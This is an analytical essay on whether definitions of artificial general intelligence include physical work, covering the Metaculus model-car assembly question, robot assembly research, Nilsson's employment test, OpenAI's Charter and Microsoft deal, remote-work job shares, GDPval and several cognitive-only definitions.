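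A developer's statement could settle the question without anyone seeing a robot build the model car. For example, a company that makes both language models and robots might publish videos of its robots assembling furniture and small engines, then announce that the same system could build the Ferrari and has met the other three criteria. The statement would be confident and refer to an existing system, and the company's record would make it fairly credible. The wording about actuators would also help the company, because it covers what the system can do *when* equipped with suitable hardware. Metaculus's administrators could still decide that a claim about an untested ability isn't credible, but the rules don't oblige them to.

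Allowing such statements makes sense because few companies would want to spend weeks on a model Ferrari just to settle a forecasting question. A rule that accepted only demonstrations could leave the question open for years after robots had the ability. But allowing statements means forecasters have to predict what companies will say and what administrators will believe, as well as what robots can do.

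A developer has to claim that its system meets these four criteria. The claims that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra would not have met this standard, because they did not refer to any test.

The committee could also decide whether a system qualifies without seeing a robot demonstration. Two votes out of three are enough, and the rules don't specify what evidence the members need.

### The weakly general AI question

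Metaculus has an older question about "weakly general" AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), which doesn't require robotics and opened seven months before Barnett's. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its full text. The two questions differ in the physical requirement and in nearly every other respect, though people often treat the difference between their forecasts as the effect of that requirement.

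| | General AI question | Weakly general AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | At least some humans can do each task | A typical college-educated person can do each task easily |
| Conversation | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest |
| Language and knowledge | 90% average on MMLU | 90% on a robust Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to |
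| Technical problems | 90% of interview-level APPS programming problems | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages |
| Action | Assemble the Ferrari or its equivalent | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms |
| Limits on training | None | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and less than 100 hours of play |
| One demonstration is enough | Explicitly, for the Turing test and the car | Not stated |
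| Committee | Can settle the question at any time | Votes only if there is a dispute |

Both questions require a unified system, and both accept a credible statement from the developers.

The general question is harder overall, but a system that met its criteria would not necessarily meet those of the weakly general one. It might assemble the car after training on millions of examples and still be unable to learn a video game in 100 hours. The weakly general question partly tests how quickly a system learns because it limits training, which the general question does not.

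### Barnett's replacement, and a complaint

Barnett later described the model-car definition as out of date and recommended a new Metaculus question he had written. It requires an AI to pass a single Turing test lasting at least two hours. The judges and the human participants they compare with the AI must all have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of those participants. With five participants, it would be enough for half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than one participant.

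The replacement contains no physical task. Barnett called the new definition clearer and more thorough, and it does avoid every ambiguity in the assembly clause. But it also changes what the question measures, because a system that can't control a robot could pass by talking well. Judges could ask it how to thread a spark plug lead, but a correct answer wouldn't show that it could do so.

Others think the model-car question is too easy. The Manifold prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether the system that resolves the question will deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid system that can't develop new capabilities for itself might meet the criteria. The creator's rough standard is that only scale and resources should keep an AGI from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. The market's probability that the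 question is too weak was 76%, but it had only seven traders, and the creator's own judgement decides the result.

Critics also argue that a company could train one neural network on all four tasks without making it good at anything else. Defenders reply that the tasks are so different that any unified system that can do them all would have to be fairly general. They have a good case for the Turing test, in which judges can ask about anything for two hours, but a much weaker one for the model car, because developers have known for years exactly which object to practise on. A kit that the judges chose on the day would test general robotic ability better, even if it were easier to build.

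### What robots have assembled

Furniture assembly is the closest well-studied task to building the model car, and it has its own AGI test. In the Ikea test, usually credited to Gary Marcus, an AI looks at the parts and instructions of a flat-pack product and controls a robot to assemble it. Like Metaculus's question, the test provides the robot body, but the Ikea products have far fewer parts. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) uses a dataset of 102 Ikea items with 754 parts in total, or about seven each. The Ferrari model has about 60 times as many parts as the average item.

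Robots have assembled furniture autonomously since at least 2013, when Knepper, Layton and colleagues at MIT presented IkeaBot (cited in *Manual2Skill++*, 2025). According to *AssemblyLens* (2026), IkeaBot coordinated several robots using plans that it inferred from geometric specifications. It would therefore have failed the requirement for human-readable instructions. Newer systems come closer to meeting it. Manual-PA predicts the order of assembly and the position of each part from instruction diagrams, and Manual2Skill turns pictures from a manual into a plan that a robot can carry out.

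In the most ambitious recent furniture result, *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two robot arms to assemble three full-size Ikea products. In simulation, the arms completed a side table in 98% of attempts, a shelf in 85% and a chair in 56%. An existing general-purpose robot model completed none of them until the researchers trained it on the task. On real arms, performance on the hardest task dropped by 16%. Every part began within 3 cm of its expected position, and the longest build took about two and a half minutes.

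Two of the simplifications matter a lot for the Ferrari. Ma and colleagues replaced the screws with magnets because they consider screwing a separate and harder problem. They also counted a small part as correctly placed if it was within 1 cm of its target along each axis, several times the width of any screw in the Ferrari kit.

Robots can easily drive screws if the job never changes. Le Fil Robotique's *Le MIRO U à six bras de Midea a fixé les vis* (2026) reports that a six-armed robot in one of Midea's factories screwed the back panels onto 100,000 washing machines in a little over three months. The figure comes from a Midea subsidiary. The robot had to learn only one kind of panel, whereas the builder of the model Ferrari rarely repeats a step more than a few times.

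*LABIT* (2026), a set of tests that covers the complete assembly of an industrial product in 59 basic operations, is a better guide to varied assembly work. A conventional controller that adjusts a robot's position and force succeeded in 82.3% of attempts to insert parts and 80% of attempts to drive screws, but it failed every time it tried to turn over one of the product's housing modules. The same failure would prevent a robot from building the Ferrari, since the builder turns the engine or one of its components over five times in stages 7 to 15 alone. A system that learned from experience might do better than this controller, but the main causes of failure, jammed parts and unstable grips, would affect any robot.

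LEGO models involve more steps than furniture, and the pieces are rigid and click together. In *WorkBenchMark* (2026), a real robot completed 9 out of 10 builds at each of the two easier difficulty levels and 7 out of 10 at the next. *BrickCraft* (2026) reports an average of 15.5 seconds per successful step, so 450 steps would take just under two hours at that pace. Its robot could continue after researchers shifted the half-built model or moved the camera, but it was less successful with longer builds.

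*BrickCraft-Duo* (2026) shows how severe that problem is and how much further training can reduce it. With only their initial training, two arms completed the two shorter models in 9 of 10 attempts, but the three longer ones in only 1 of 15. After the researchers trained them further on selected skills, the arms completed the longer models in 11 of 15 attempts. A person still placed the first brick each time.

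None of these robots comes close to building the Ferrari. No published system handles small screws, flexible leads, glue, decals and hundreds of dependent steps together, and the best results on each part of the problem rely on simplifications that the kit doesn't allow. Progress during 2026 was fast enough that a forecast of several decades would be hard to defend, but a robot that finished the car next year would be a large jump from anything researchers have published.

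### Which criteria remain

AI systems have clearly met the exam criterion in its current form. OpenAI reported a score above 90% on MMLU for its o1 model in September 2024. AI systems have probably also reached the programming standard, since models now routinely handle programming much harder than interview problems. But developers have largely moved from APPS to more difficult tests, so confirming this may require someone to run an old test or a developer to vouch for the result.

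It is less certain that AI has met the Turing test requirement. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that GPT-4.5 had passed a test equivalent to the one in the *weakly general* question. Mollick also counted the Winograd and SAT criteria as met, which left only *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, so they might not accept the claim about GPT-4.5. Even if they did, the result would not satisfy the general question, which requires two hours of hostile questioning with images and audio.

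Of the criteria still outstanding, assembly is therefore the furthest from being met. If both tests were held next month, an existing AI system might pass the two-hour Turing test, but no robot described in the published research could be expected to finish assembling the model Ferrari.

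## The employment test and economically valuable work

The coffee test and the model car test each involve a single task that a developer can prepare a system for. Definitions based on paid work cover thousands of jobs, which makes them much harder to prepare for. These definitions need to specify how much of that work a machine must do, and whether physical work such as washing dishes counts the same as desk work such as checking contracts.

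### Nilsson's employment test

In the 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, rather than hold a conversation. The Foresight Institute reproduces the article's central passage. Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the test gives partial credit, unlike the coffee test.

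To show which jobs he meant, Nilsson printed a sample of 22 from America's Job Bank. The same 22 appear in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), which put the full list at more than 1,500. Nilsson did not sort the sample. The grouping below is rough, and a few jobs could go in a different row.

| What the job mainly requires | Jobs in the sample | Number |
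|---|---|---|
| Working with the hands | Maid and housekeeping cleaner; roofer's helper; farm, greenhouse or nursery worker; dishwasher; home health aide; small engine repairer; engine and machine assembler; hand packer | 8 |
| Being there in person | Receptionist; library assistant; lodging manager; tour guide; security guard; retail salesperson | 6 |
| Reading, writing, calculating or talking | Meeting planner; financial examiner; computer programmer; procurement and sales engineer; paralegal; proofreader; geographer; marriage and family counselor | 8 |

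An AI without a body that did every job in the last row would score 8 out of 22, or 36%. It might also do some of the jobs in the middle row, since a screen in a hotel lobby can greet guests and a camera can watch a car park. Doing all six would raise its score to 64%. But some of these jobs also involve physical work, since a library assistant shelves books and a security guard sometimes has to walk over to check something.

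Nilsson clearly meant the employment test to include manual labour. In a history of AI, he explained that the test covered every kind of paid job, "from skilled and unskilled labor to managerial and office work" (Nilsson, 2010). Few definitions of AGI are as explicit about manual labour.

The pass mark is less clear. Taken literally, the test requires all the jobs, but the article's abstract refers to automating "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", which changes the threshold from all to most and the unit from jobs to tasks. Adams and colleagues quoted the abstract when they adopted Nilsson's idea as a practical goal for AGI research. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of it.

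"Fraction of these jobs" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to job titles or to positions. If it refers to job titles, geographers count as much as retail salespeople. If it refers to positions, a machine that could do retail sales would score much higher than one that could do geography, because far more people work in retail sales.

The scoring also doesn't require generality. A thousand narrow machines, each built for one job, would get the same fraction as a single machine that had learned all thousand jobs. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could be taught any of thousands of jobs, and argued against automating work with special-purpose ones. To test for that generality, a judge would have to count only the jobs that one system can do or learn.

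Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". Humans do them collectively, but no one person does them all, and a paralegal who can't repair a small engine is still generally intelligent. Nilsson's emphasis on teachable systems suggests a better answer, because most paralegals could learn to repair engines if they had to. A test based on that idea would give a machine an unfamiliar job and the training a human recruit gets, then measure whether it became competent.

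Nilsson had proposed a similar challenge in 1996, in which a robot would run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. People in the building could give it any task they might reasonably expect of it, given its sensors and moving parts. This limits the challenge to tasks the robot's body allows. The employment test has no such limit, so a machine with no arms scores nothing for washing dishes, however well it understands the job.

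Others have proposed a single job as the test. In an article summarized by MIT News, the MIT professor David Mindell suggested the duties of a home health aide, a job on Nilsson's list, as a work-based Turing test. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also gave a robot that provides physical care to an ageing person at home as the first of his two examples of AGI, and said it should do as well as a person could be expected to in similar circumstances. Care work is a demanding test because the aide has to handle a frail person safely as well as talk to them, but a single job has the same weakness as the coffee test.

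### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is stricter than Nilsson's test in that the systems must do better than people, not just acceptably, but more lenient in that "most" lets them fail at a large part of the work. "Highly autonomous" would presumably exclude a home robot that needs a remote operator for most chores.

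The definition does not mention manual work. The natural reading is that manual work counts, because customers pay for work such as roofing, which makes it economically valuable. Even on this reading, an AI could meet the definition without doing any manual work, as long as the remaining work makes up more than half of the total.

A narrower reading limits "work" to what software can do. OpenAI's descriptions of AGI sometimes suggest this reading. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor bodies. However, the Charter does not limit work to computer tasks, though OpenAI could easily have added that limit. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the Charter's definition has not changed since at least March 2019.

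The two readings matter for the claims about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's strengths as computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which involves handling objects. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

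Critics also applied different standards. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that Astra had matched all human *cognitive* capabilities, which is a different test from the Charter's. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney used the Charter and objected that deciding what counts as economically valuable work is a value judgement. For example, a daughter's care for a relative has no value by this measure, although the same care from an agency does.

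### AGI in the agreements with Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. Under the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. As Willison points out, the Charter's definition is too vague for such a contract.

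The companies later agreed on a more concrete test. Willison quotes a December 2024 report that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. An accountant can estimate profit, but profit doesn't measure the range of tasks a system can do. A robot that could do every manual job at a loss would not qualify, even though software that did only one thing extremely well might.

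In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the verification process had not changed.

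Two months later the companies rewrote the agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

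The day before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles for the company. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described them as less focused on AGI than the Charter. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era in September changed none of the published terms with Microsoft, and no panel had to check it. The Charter's definition remains, but nobody outside OpenAI has the job of applying it.

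### Is remote work "most" work?

Suppose an AI outperforms people at every job that can be done entirely from home, and can do nothing else. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates how much of the US economy those jobs make up. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know how much work could continue during the pandemic, but their figures fit this question well because a job that someone can do from home is usually one that a machine could do through a computer.

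Dingel and Neiman used two government-sponsored surveys of workers in almost 1,000 occupations. They classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if it met any one of 15 conditions. Some conditions are physical, such as workers spending most of the day walking or running, or rating the handling of objects as very important. Others concern the setting, such as working outdoors every day, dealing with violent people every week or working directly with the public. Dingel and Neiman then combined the results with 2018 figures on employment and pay.

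"How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?" (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home. These jobs usually pay more than others and account for 46% of wages, assuming that all occupations work the same hours. An AI that could do only these jobs would therefore fall short of "most" work by either measure. To pass half of all jobs, it would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining jobs, but to pass half of all wages, it would need only jobs that account for about 7% of the remaining wages.

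With a margin this small, minor classification decisions matter. Dingel and Neiman counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which made sense when schools had closed. Reclassifying them would cut the 37% to about 31%. On the other hand, 14% of employment is in occupations that met only one of the 15 conditions, most often working directly with the public, which an AI may be able to do through a screen or a telephone. If it could do every job in that 14%, its share of jobs would rise to 51%, but it still could not do the ones that met a physical condition.

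The result also depends on which places are counted. The Charter refers to "humans", not only Americans, and the share of jobs that can be done remotely is smaller in poorer countries. It is below 25% in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Within the United States, it ranges from 51% around San Jose, in Silicon Valley, to 28% around Fort Myers, Florida.

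| How one measures the work | Share open to an AI without a body | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs | 37% | No |
| US jobs, with teachers counted as on-site | About 31% | No |
| US wages | 46% | No |
| Jobs around San Jose | 51% | Barely |
| Wages around San Jose | 66% | Yes |
| Wages around Fort Myers | 34% | No |
| Nilsson's 22 job titles | 36%, or 64% with the six in-person jobs | Depends on those six |

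These are the best results the AI could get, because they assume it beats people at all remote work. If it beat them at only 90% of that work by value, its share of US wages would be 41%.

Measuring by wages creates another problem, because successful automation changes the wages. If AI cut total pay in remote jobs by half and other pay stayed the same, remote work would make up 30% of wages instead of 46%. The AI would then be further from doing "most" work as measured by wages, because it had made remote work cheaper. A definition can avoid this by fixing a date, as Nilsson's book does, perhaps by accident, with the phrase "what we *now* pay humans to do".

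### Jobs and tasks

Counting tasks gives a different answer from counting whole jobs because few jobs are purely manual or purely mental. A nurse writes up notes and plans care, but also lifts patients and changes dressings. An AI that did all the paperwork would be doing a good part of the nurse's tasks, but it would not count as doing the job. If an accountant has to visit a warehouse, an AI could do nearly all of the accountant's tasks and still not the whole job.

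If physical tasks took up 5% of working time in the jobs people can do from home, and desk tasks took up 25% of working time in all other jobs, an AI that did all the desk work would cover 35% of total working time from the first group and 16% from the second. The total would be 51%, just enough for "most". If desk tasks took up only 20% of working time in the second group, the total would be 48% and the AI would fail the test. These task shares are invented, but they show that a small change in them can determine whether the AI passes.

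Weighting the same tasks by pay is more favourable to the AI. If desk work makes up 20% of on-site jobs and pay is spread evenly over each worker's hours, the AI would cover about 55% of wages. It would still pass if desk work made up only 12% of those jobs. So the measure most favourable to an AI without a body is probably tasks weighted by wages, and the least favourable is whole jobs. The Charter's "work" could mean either.

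There are good reasons to count whole jobs rather than tasks. An employer can't dismiss a nurse just because software has taken over the notes, and the physical tasks that remain may be the reason the job exists. But counting whole jobs understates the change, since a hospital may need fewer nurses if they spend no time on paperwork. A company that wants to claim AGI under the Charter will find it easiest to count tasks, which a sceptic will dispute by counting jobs.

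### What GDPval measures

To build a benchmark of economically valuable work, OpenAI had to narrow the idea to something graders could check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Within each sector, the researchers chose occupations that had a large total wage bill and were mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks did not require physical work. The digital requirement excluded roofers, dishwashers and hand packers.

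Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work, each ending in something a computer can deliver, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's version with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. A model's score is usually the percentage of comparisons in which the experts rated its work at least as good as the human's.

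The benchmark's 44 occupations include registered nurses, although Dingel and Neiman found that only about 5% of jobs in the wider group of healthcare practitioners could be done from home. The benchmark tests nurses' documents, such as care plans, but not their physical care of patients. A high score in nursing is therefore good evidence that a system can write these documents, but very little evidence that it can help patients out of bed.

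GDPval scores have risen quickly. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reported that GPT-4o scored 13.7% and GPT-5 nearly three times as much. It added that OpenAI had acknowledged that the test covered only a very limited part of what people do in their jobs. The little-known technology site Argus Report gives a score of 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

The record for the newest model is patchier. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval. *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?*, a blog post from the software company Arbisoft, relays Artificial Analysis's finding that Astra did considerably worse on that version but gained about as much on another test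 of office work. Astra may well be better at professional work overall. Still, it is odd to announce the AGI era without a result on the benchmark closest to the company's definition of AGI.

Even a very high score would fall far short of "most economically valuable work". In an occupation that only just qualified, with 60% of its tasks digital, an AI that matched or beat professionals on 83% of the digital tasks would cover about 50% of all the occupation's tasks. Some of that 50% would be ties, and the Charter requires systems to outperform people. The experts also judged finished documents written to a clear brief. Writing to a brief is easier than working out what a client needs, so the scores don't establish that the systems are "highly autonomous".

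A software company has good reasons to start with file-based tasks, since testing a job like roofing would require roofs, robots and safety inspections. GDPval is not a bad benchmark for leaving such work out, but it would be a mistake to read 83% as a share of the economy.

### Ability without enough robots

A robot may be able to do a job long before there are enough robots to do it everywhere. Someone could object that a definition based on work confuses ability with deployment, since AI might have all the necessary abilities while nearly all roofers are still human.

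Nilsson's test survives this objection because it counts the jobs that machines *can* do. In the 2010 book, Nilsson wrote that human-level AI implies at least "knowing how to build" machines that do what people do for pay. A single robot that works competently as a roofer's helper would therefore be enough to count that job. The Charter is less clear, because "outperform" could describe what systems can do or what they actually do across the economy.

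The delay is short for remote work, since a company can copy software almost instantly, though customers and regulators may take longer. For physical work it could be several years. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated this delay in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI. They put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoid robots and noted that buyers mostly wanted them for research or marketing. Output had been doubling every six months, but they did not trust the trend to continue because it started from such a small base.

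The tightest limit on production is the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Very dexterous hands could triple or more than triple the number of reducers per robot, so the robots best suited to fine manual work might also be the slowest to produce in large numbers. Software may reduce the need for such hands, since robots have already done precise work with simple grippers.

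A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant.

Denain and Rivière worked through a case in which robots become useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. They considered a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They thought anything above 15 million would need unusually good luck.

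Those numbers are small compared with the workforce. Dingel and Neiman's figures for teachers imply roughly 145 million US jobs, of which about 90 million can't be done from home. An AI that already did all the remote jobs would have to do about 19 million more to reach half of all jobs. If each robot replaced one worker and every robot went to the United States, filling those 19 million jobs would take more than six years at 3 million robots a year, or about two years at 10 million.

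One robot per worker is only a rough guide. A robot that never stopped could work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. But Rivière and Denain's earlier review found robots working at a third to a tenth of human speed. At those speeds, a robot that never stopped would do the work of between 0.4 and 1.4 people. Many jobs may also suit cheaper machines than humanoids, such as robotic arms, which factories already buy in the hundreds of thousands.

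If AGI means ability, these production limits don't affect when it arrives, except that someone must first build a few working robots. If it means work that machines have taken over, the limits could delay it by several years after the first capable robot, even with unlimited money. The delay might be shorter than these figures suggest, because Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers and factory workers would run the expansion. They left out robots that build other robots, though they expected such robots to speed up production once the first few waves were at work.

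## Definitions limited to remote or cognitive work

A shortage of robots cannot delay AGI if the definition includes no physical tasks. Some definitions exclude physical tasks, others exclude physical abilities such as dexterity, and a third kind gives the AI a computer and counts any task a person could do with one. All three include an accountant's spreadsheet work, but they differ on whether surgery performed by remote control counts.

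### Levels of AGI

In Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. A system counts as general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above the lowest level, the paper compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults fluent in English.

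| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Because the standard applies only to "most" tasks, a Competent AGI could do nearly half of them badly. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions, but they match the one in OpenAI's Charter with Exceptional AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging, one level below Competent.

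"Levels of AGI" leaves physical tasks out of its definition because most definitions already focus on cognitive tasks and AI's physical capabilities seem to lag behind its other capabilities. The paper also argues that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. It accepts that an AI might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. A body would then help developers reach AGI, but it would still not be part of the test.

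The first two reasons are weak. Common usage may be mistaken, and a lag in robotics affects when machines will do physical work, not whether that work belongs in the definition. The third is better, but it fits poorly with their requirement that an AGI be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. They require those abilities because they consider them essential to generality. They also say that physical skill adds to generality, so they need a further reason to treat it as optional.

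Morris and colleagues also doubt that OpenAI meant its Charter to cover robots, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. But OpenAI published the Charter in 2018, so the closure is poor evidence of what it meant at the time.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The researchers start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. They select ten broad abilities, break each into narrower ones, and give the AI the kinds of test that psychologists give people. Each broad ability is worth 10%, and a system must score 100% to be AGI.

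| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
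| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Because AGI requires a full score, a system cannot make up for a missing ability with strength in others. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, so it would have reached only 90% even with perfect scores on everything else. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so its 57% score does not reflect current systems.

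Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This was their choice, since Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has categories for both. The tests still include some movement that can be conveyed through a screen or loudspeaker. The speed tests include moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and the hearing tests include keeping time with a piece of music by playing or humming along.

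Gary Marcus, one of the paper's many authors, had earlier proposed that an AI should be able to cook in any kitchen. The two standards are compatible if he meant cooking as one sign of general intelligence among several, but an AI could score 100% on the paper's definition without being able to cook.

The definition also leaves out professional expertise. A well-educated adult usually can't audit a company, so an AI could score 100% without being able to audit one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they don't offer the score as a prediction of how many jobs AI will automate.

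### The AI as a remote employee

Other definitions treat the AI as a remote worker. In January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed one as a practical test, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional. Both get a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. The judge might train them as call-centre operators, have them take calls, and give them feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

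Ng leaves out physical work because the public takes AGI to mean computers that can do most or all knowledge work. Ng's larger aim was to reduce hype. Ng complained that companies predicting AGI within months were using a much lower standard than the public does, and that this misled students choosing what to study and executives choosing projects. Ng would count it as a good result if every AI failed Ng's test.

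The judge keeps the work secret until the test begins, so developers can't train for it as they could for the coffee test or the model car. The test also comes close to providing what Nilsson's employment test needed, a way to check that one system can learn an unfamiliar job. But Ng doesn't specify how many trials an AI must pass. An AI that matches skilled people at 60% of the jobs a judge might choose would have a 60% chance of passing a single trial, but only about an 8% chance of passing five in a row.

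Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A company would take on this AI like a new employee, and it would message colleagues, use the company's software, and spend weeks completing a large project independently. Aschenbrenner focused on computer work because AI research consists largely of it. An AI that automated this research could speed up the development of its successors before anyone had built a capable robot. Aschenbrenner considered robotics mainly a software problem and expected those successors to solve it, so AI would be able to do physical work fairly soon after AGI.

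Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has every means of working online that a person has. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself.

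That permission to control equipment makes a large difference because much of Amodei's essay concerns curing diseases, which requires experiments on real cells and patients. An AI without access to laboratory equipment would be of limited use for this. As in Gubrud's 1997 definition, the AI has to run machinery that somebody else provides.

### Three jobs on the border

*A Definition of AGI* scores abilities rather than jobs. The other four definitions can be applied to particular jobs, and the table gives the most natural reading of each.

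| Definition | Surgeon operating through a robot | Scientist instructing a technician | Manager who must walk a building site |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Unclear | Included | Desk work included, walk excluded |
| Turing-AGI Test | Only if the judge connects the computer to a surgical robot | Included | Only if somebody on site carries a camera |
| Drop-in remote worker | Only where surgeons already work remotely | Included | Excluded as a whole job |
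| Powerful AI | Included, but with no stated level of skill | Included | Included if a robot or drone can make the rounds |

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified picture of the inside of the patient, and moves a pair of hand controls. Instruments in the patient's body follow the movements on a smaller scale. The console is usually in the same room as the patient, but in 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg.

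Everything those surgeons contributed to the operation travelled down a cable, just as an accountant's work does. The operation was as physical as any other surgery if a physical task is one that consists of moving matter, but it was not physical if such a task requires the worker to be present. Morris and colleagues define cognitive tasks only as non-physical ones, which leaves unclear whether remote surgery counts as cognitive. They probably meant to exclude surgery, because they discuss the exclusion of physical tasks in terms of whether AGI needs a robot body.

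Amodei's definition allows the AI to operate robots. But it compares the AI with Nobel laureates in fields such as biology and mathematics, and an excellent biologist may be a poor surgeon. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still control surgical instruments clumsily.

These definitions all include the work of a scientist who designs an experiment, sends instructions to a technician and analyses the results, because the technician does the physical part. Amodei expects AI to do biology this way when it doesn't control laboratory robots directly, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

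When an AI directs a laboratory technician, it is hard to tell how much the technician contributes. An instruction to mix a sample gently works only if the person reading it knows how gently. If a robot replaced the technician, the AI would have to provide that knowledge itself, either as exact settings or by controlling the robot's arm. If instructing a person counts as doing the work, an AI could get credit for making coffee in a stranger's home by telling the householder where to pour the water. One test is to replace the technician with a careful person who has no laboratory training. If the experiments then fail, the technician was providing skill as well as physical labor, and the AI should not get credit for the whole job.

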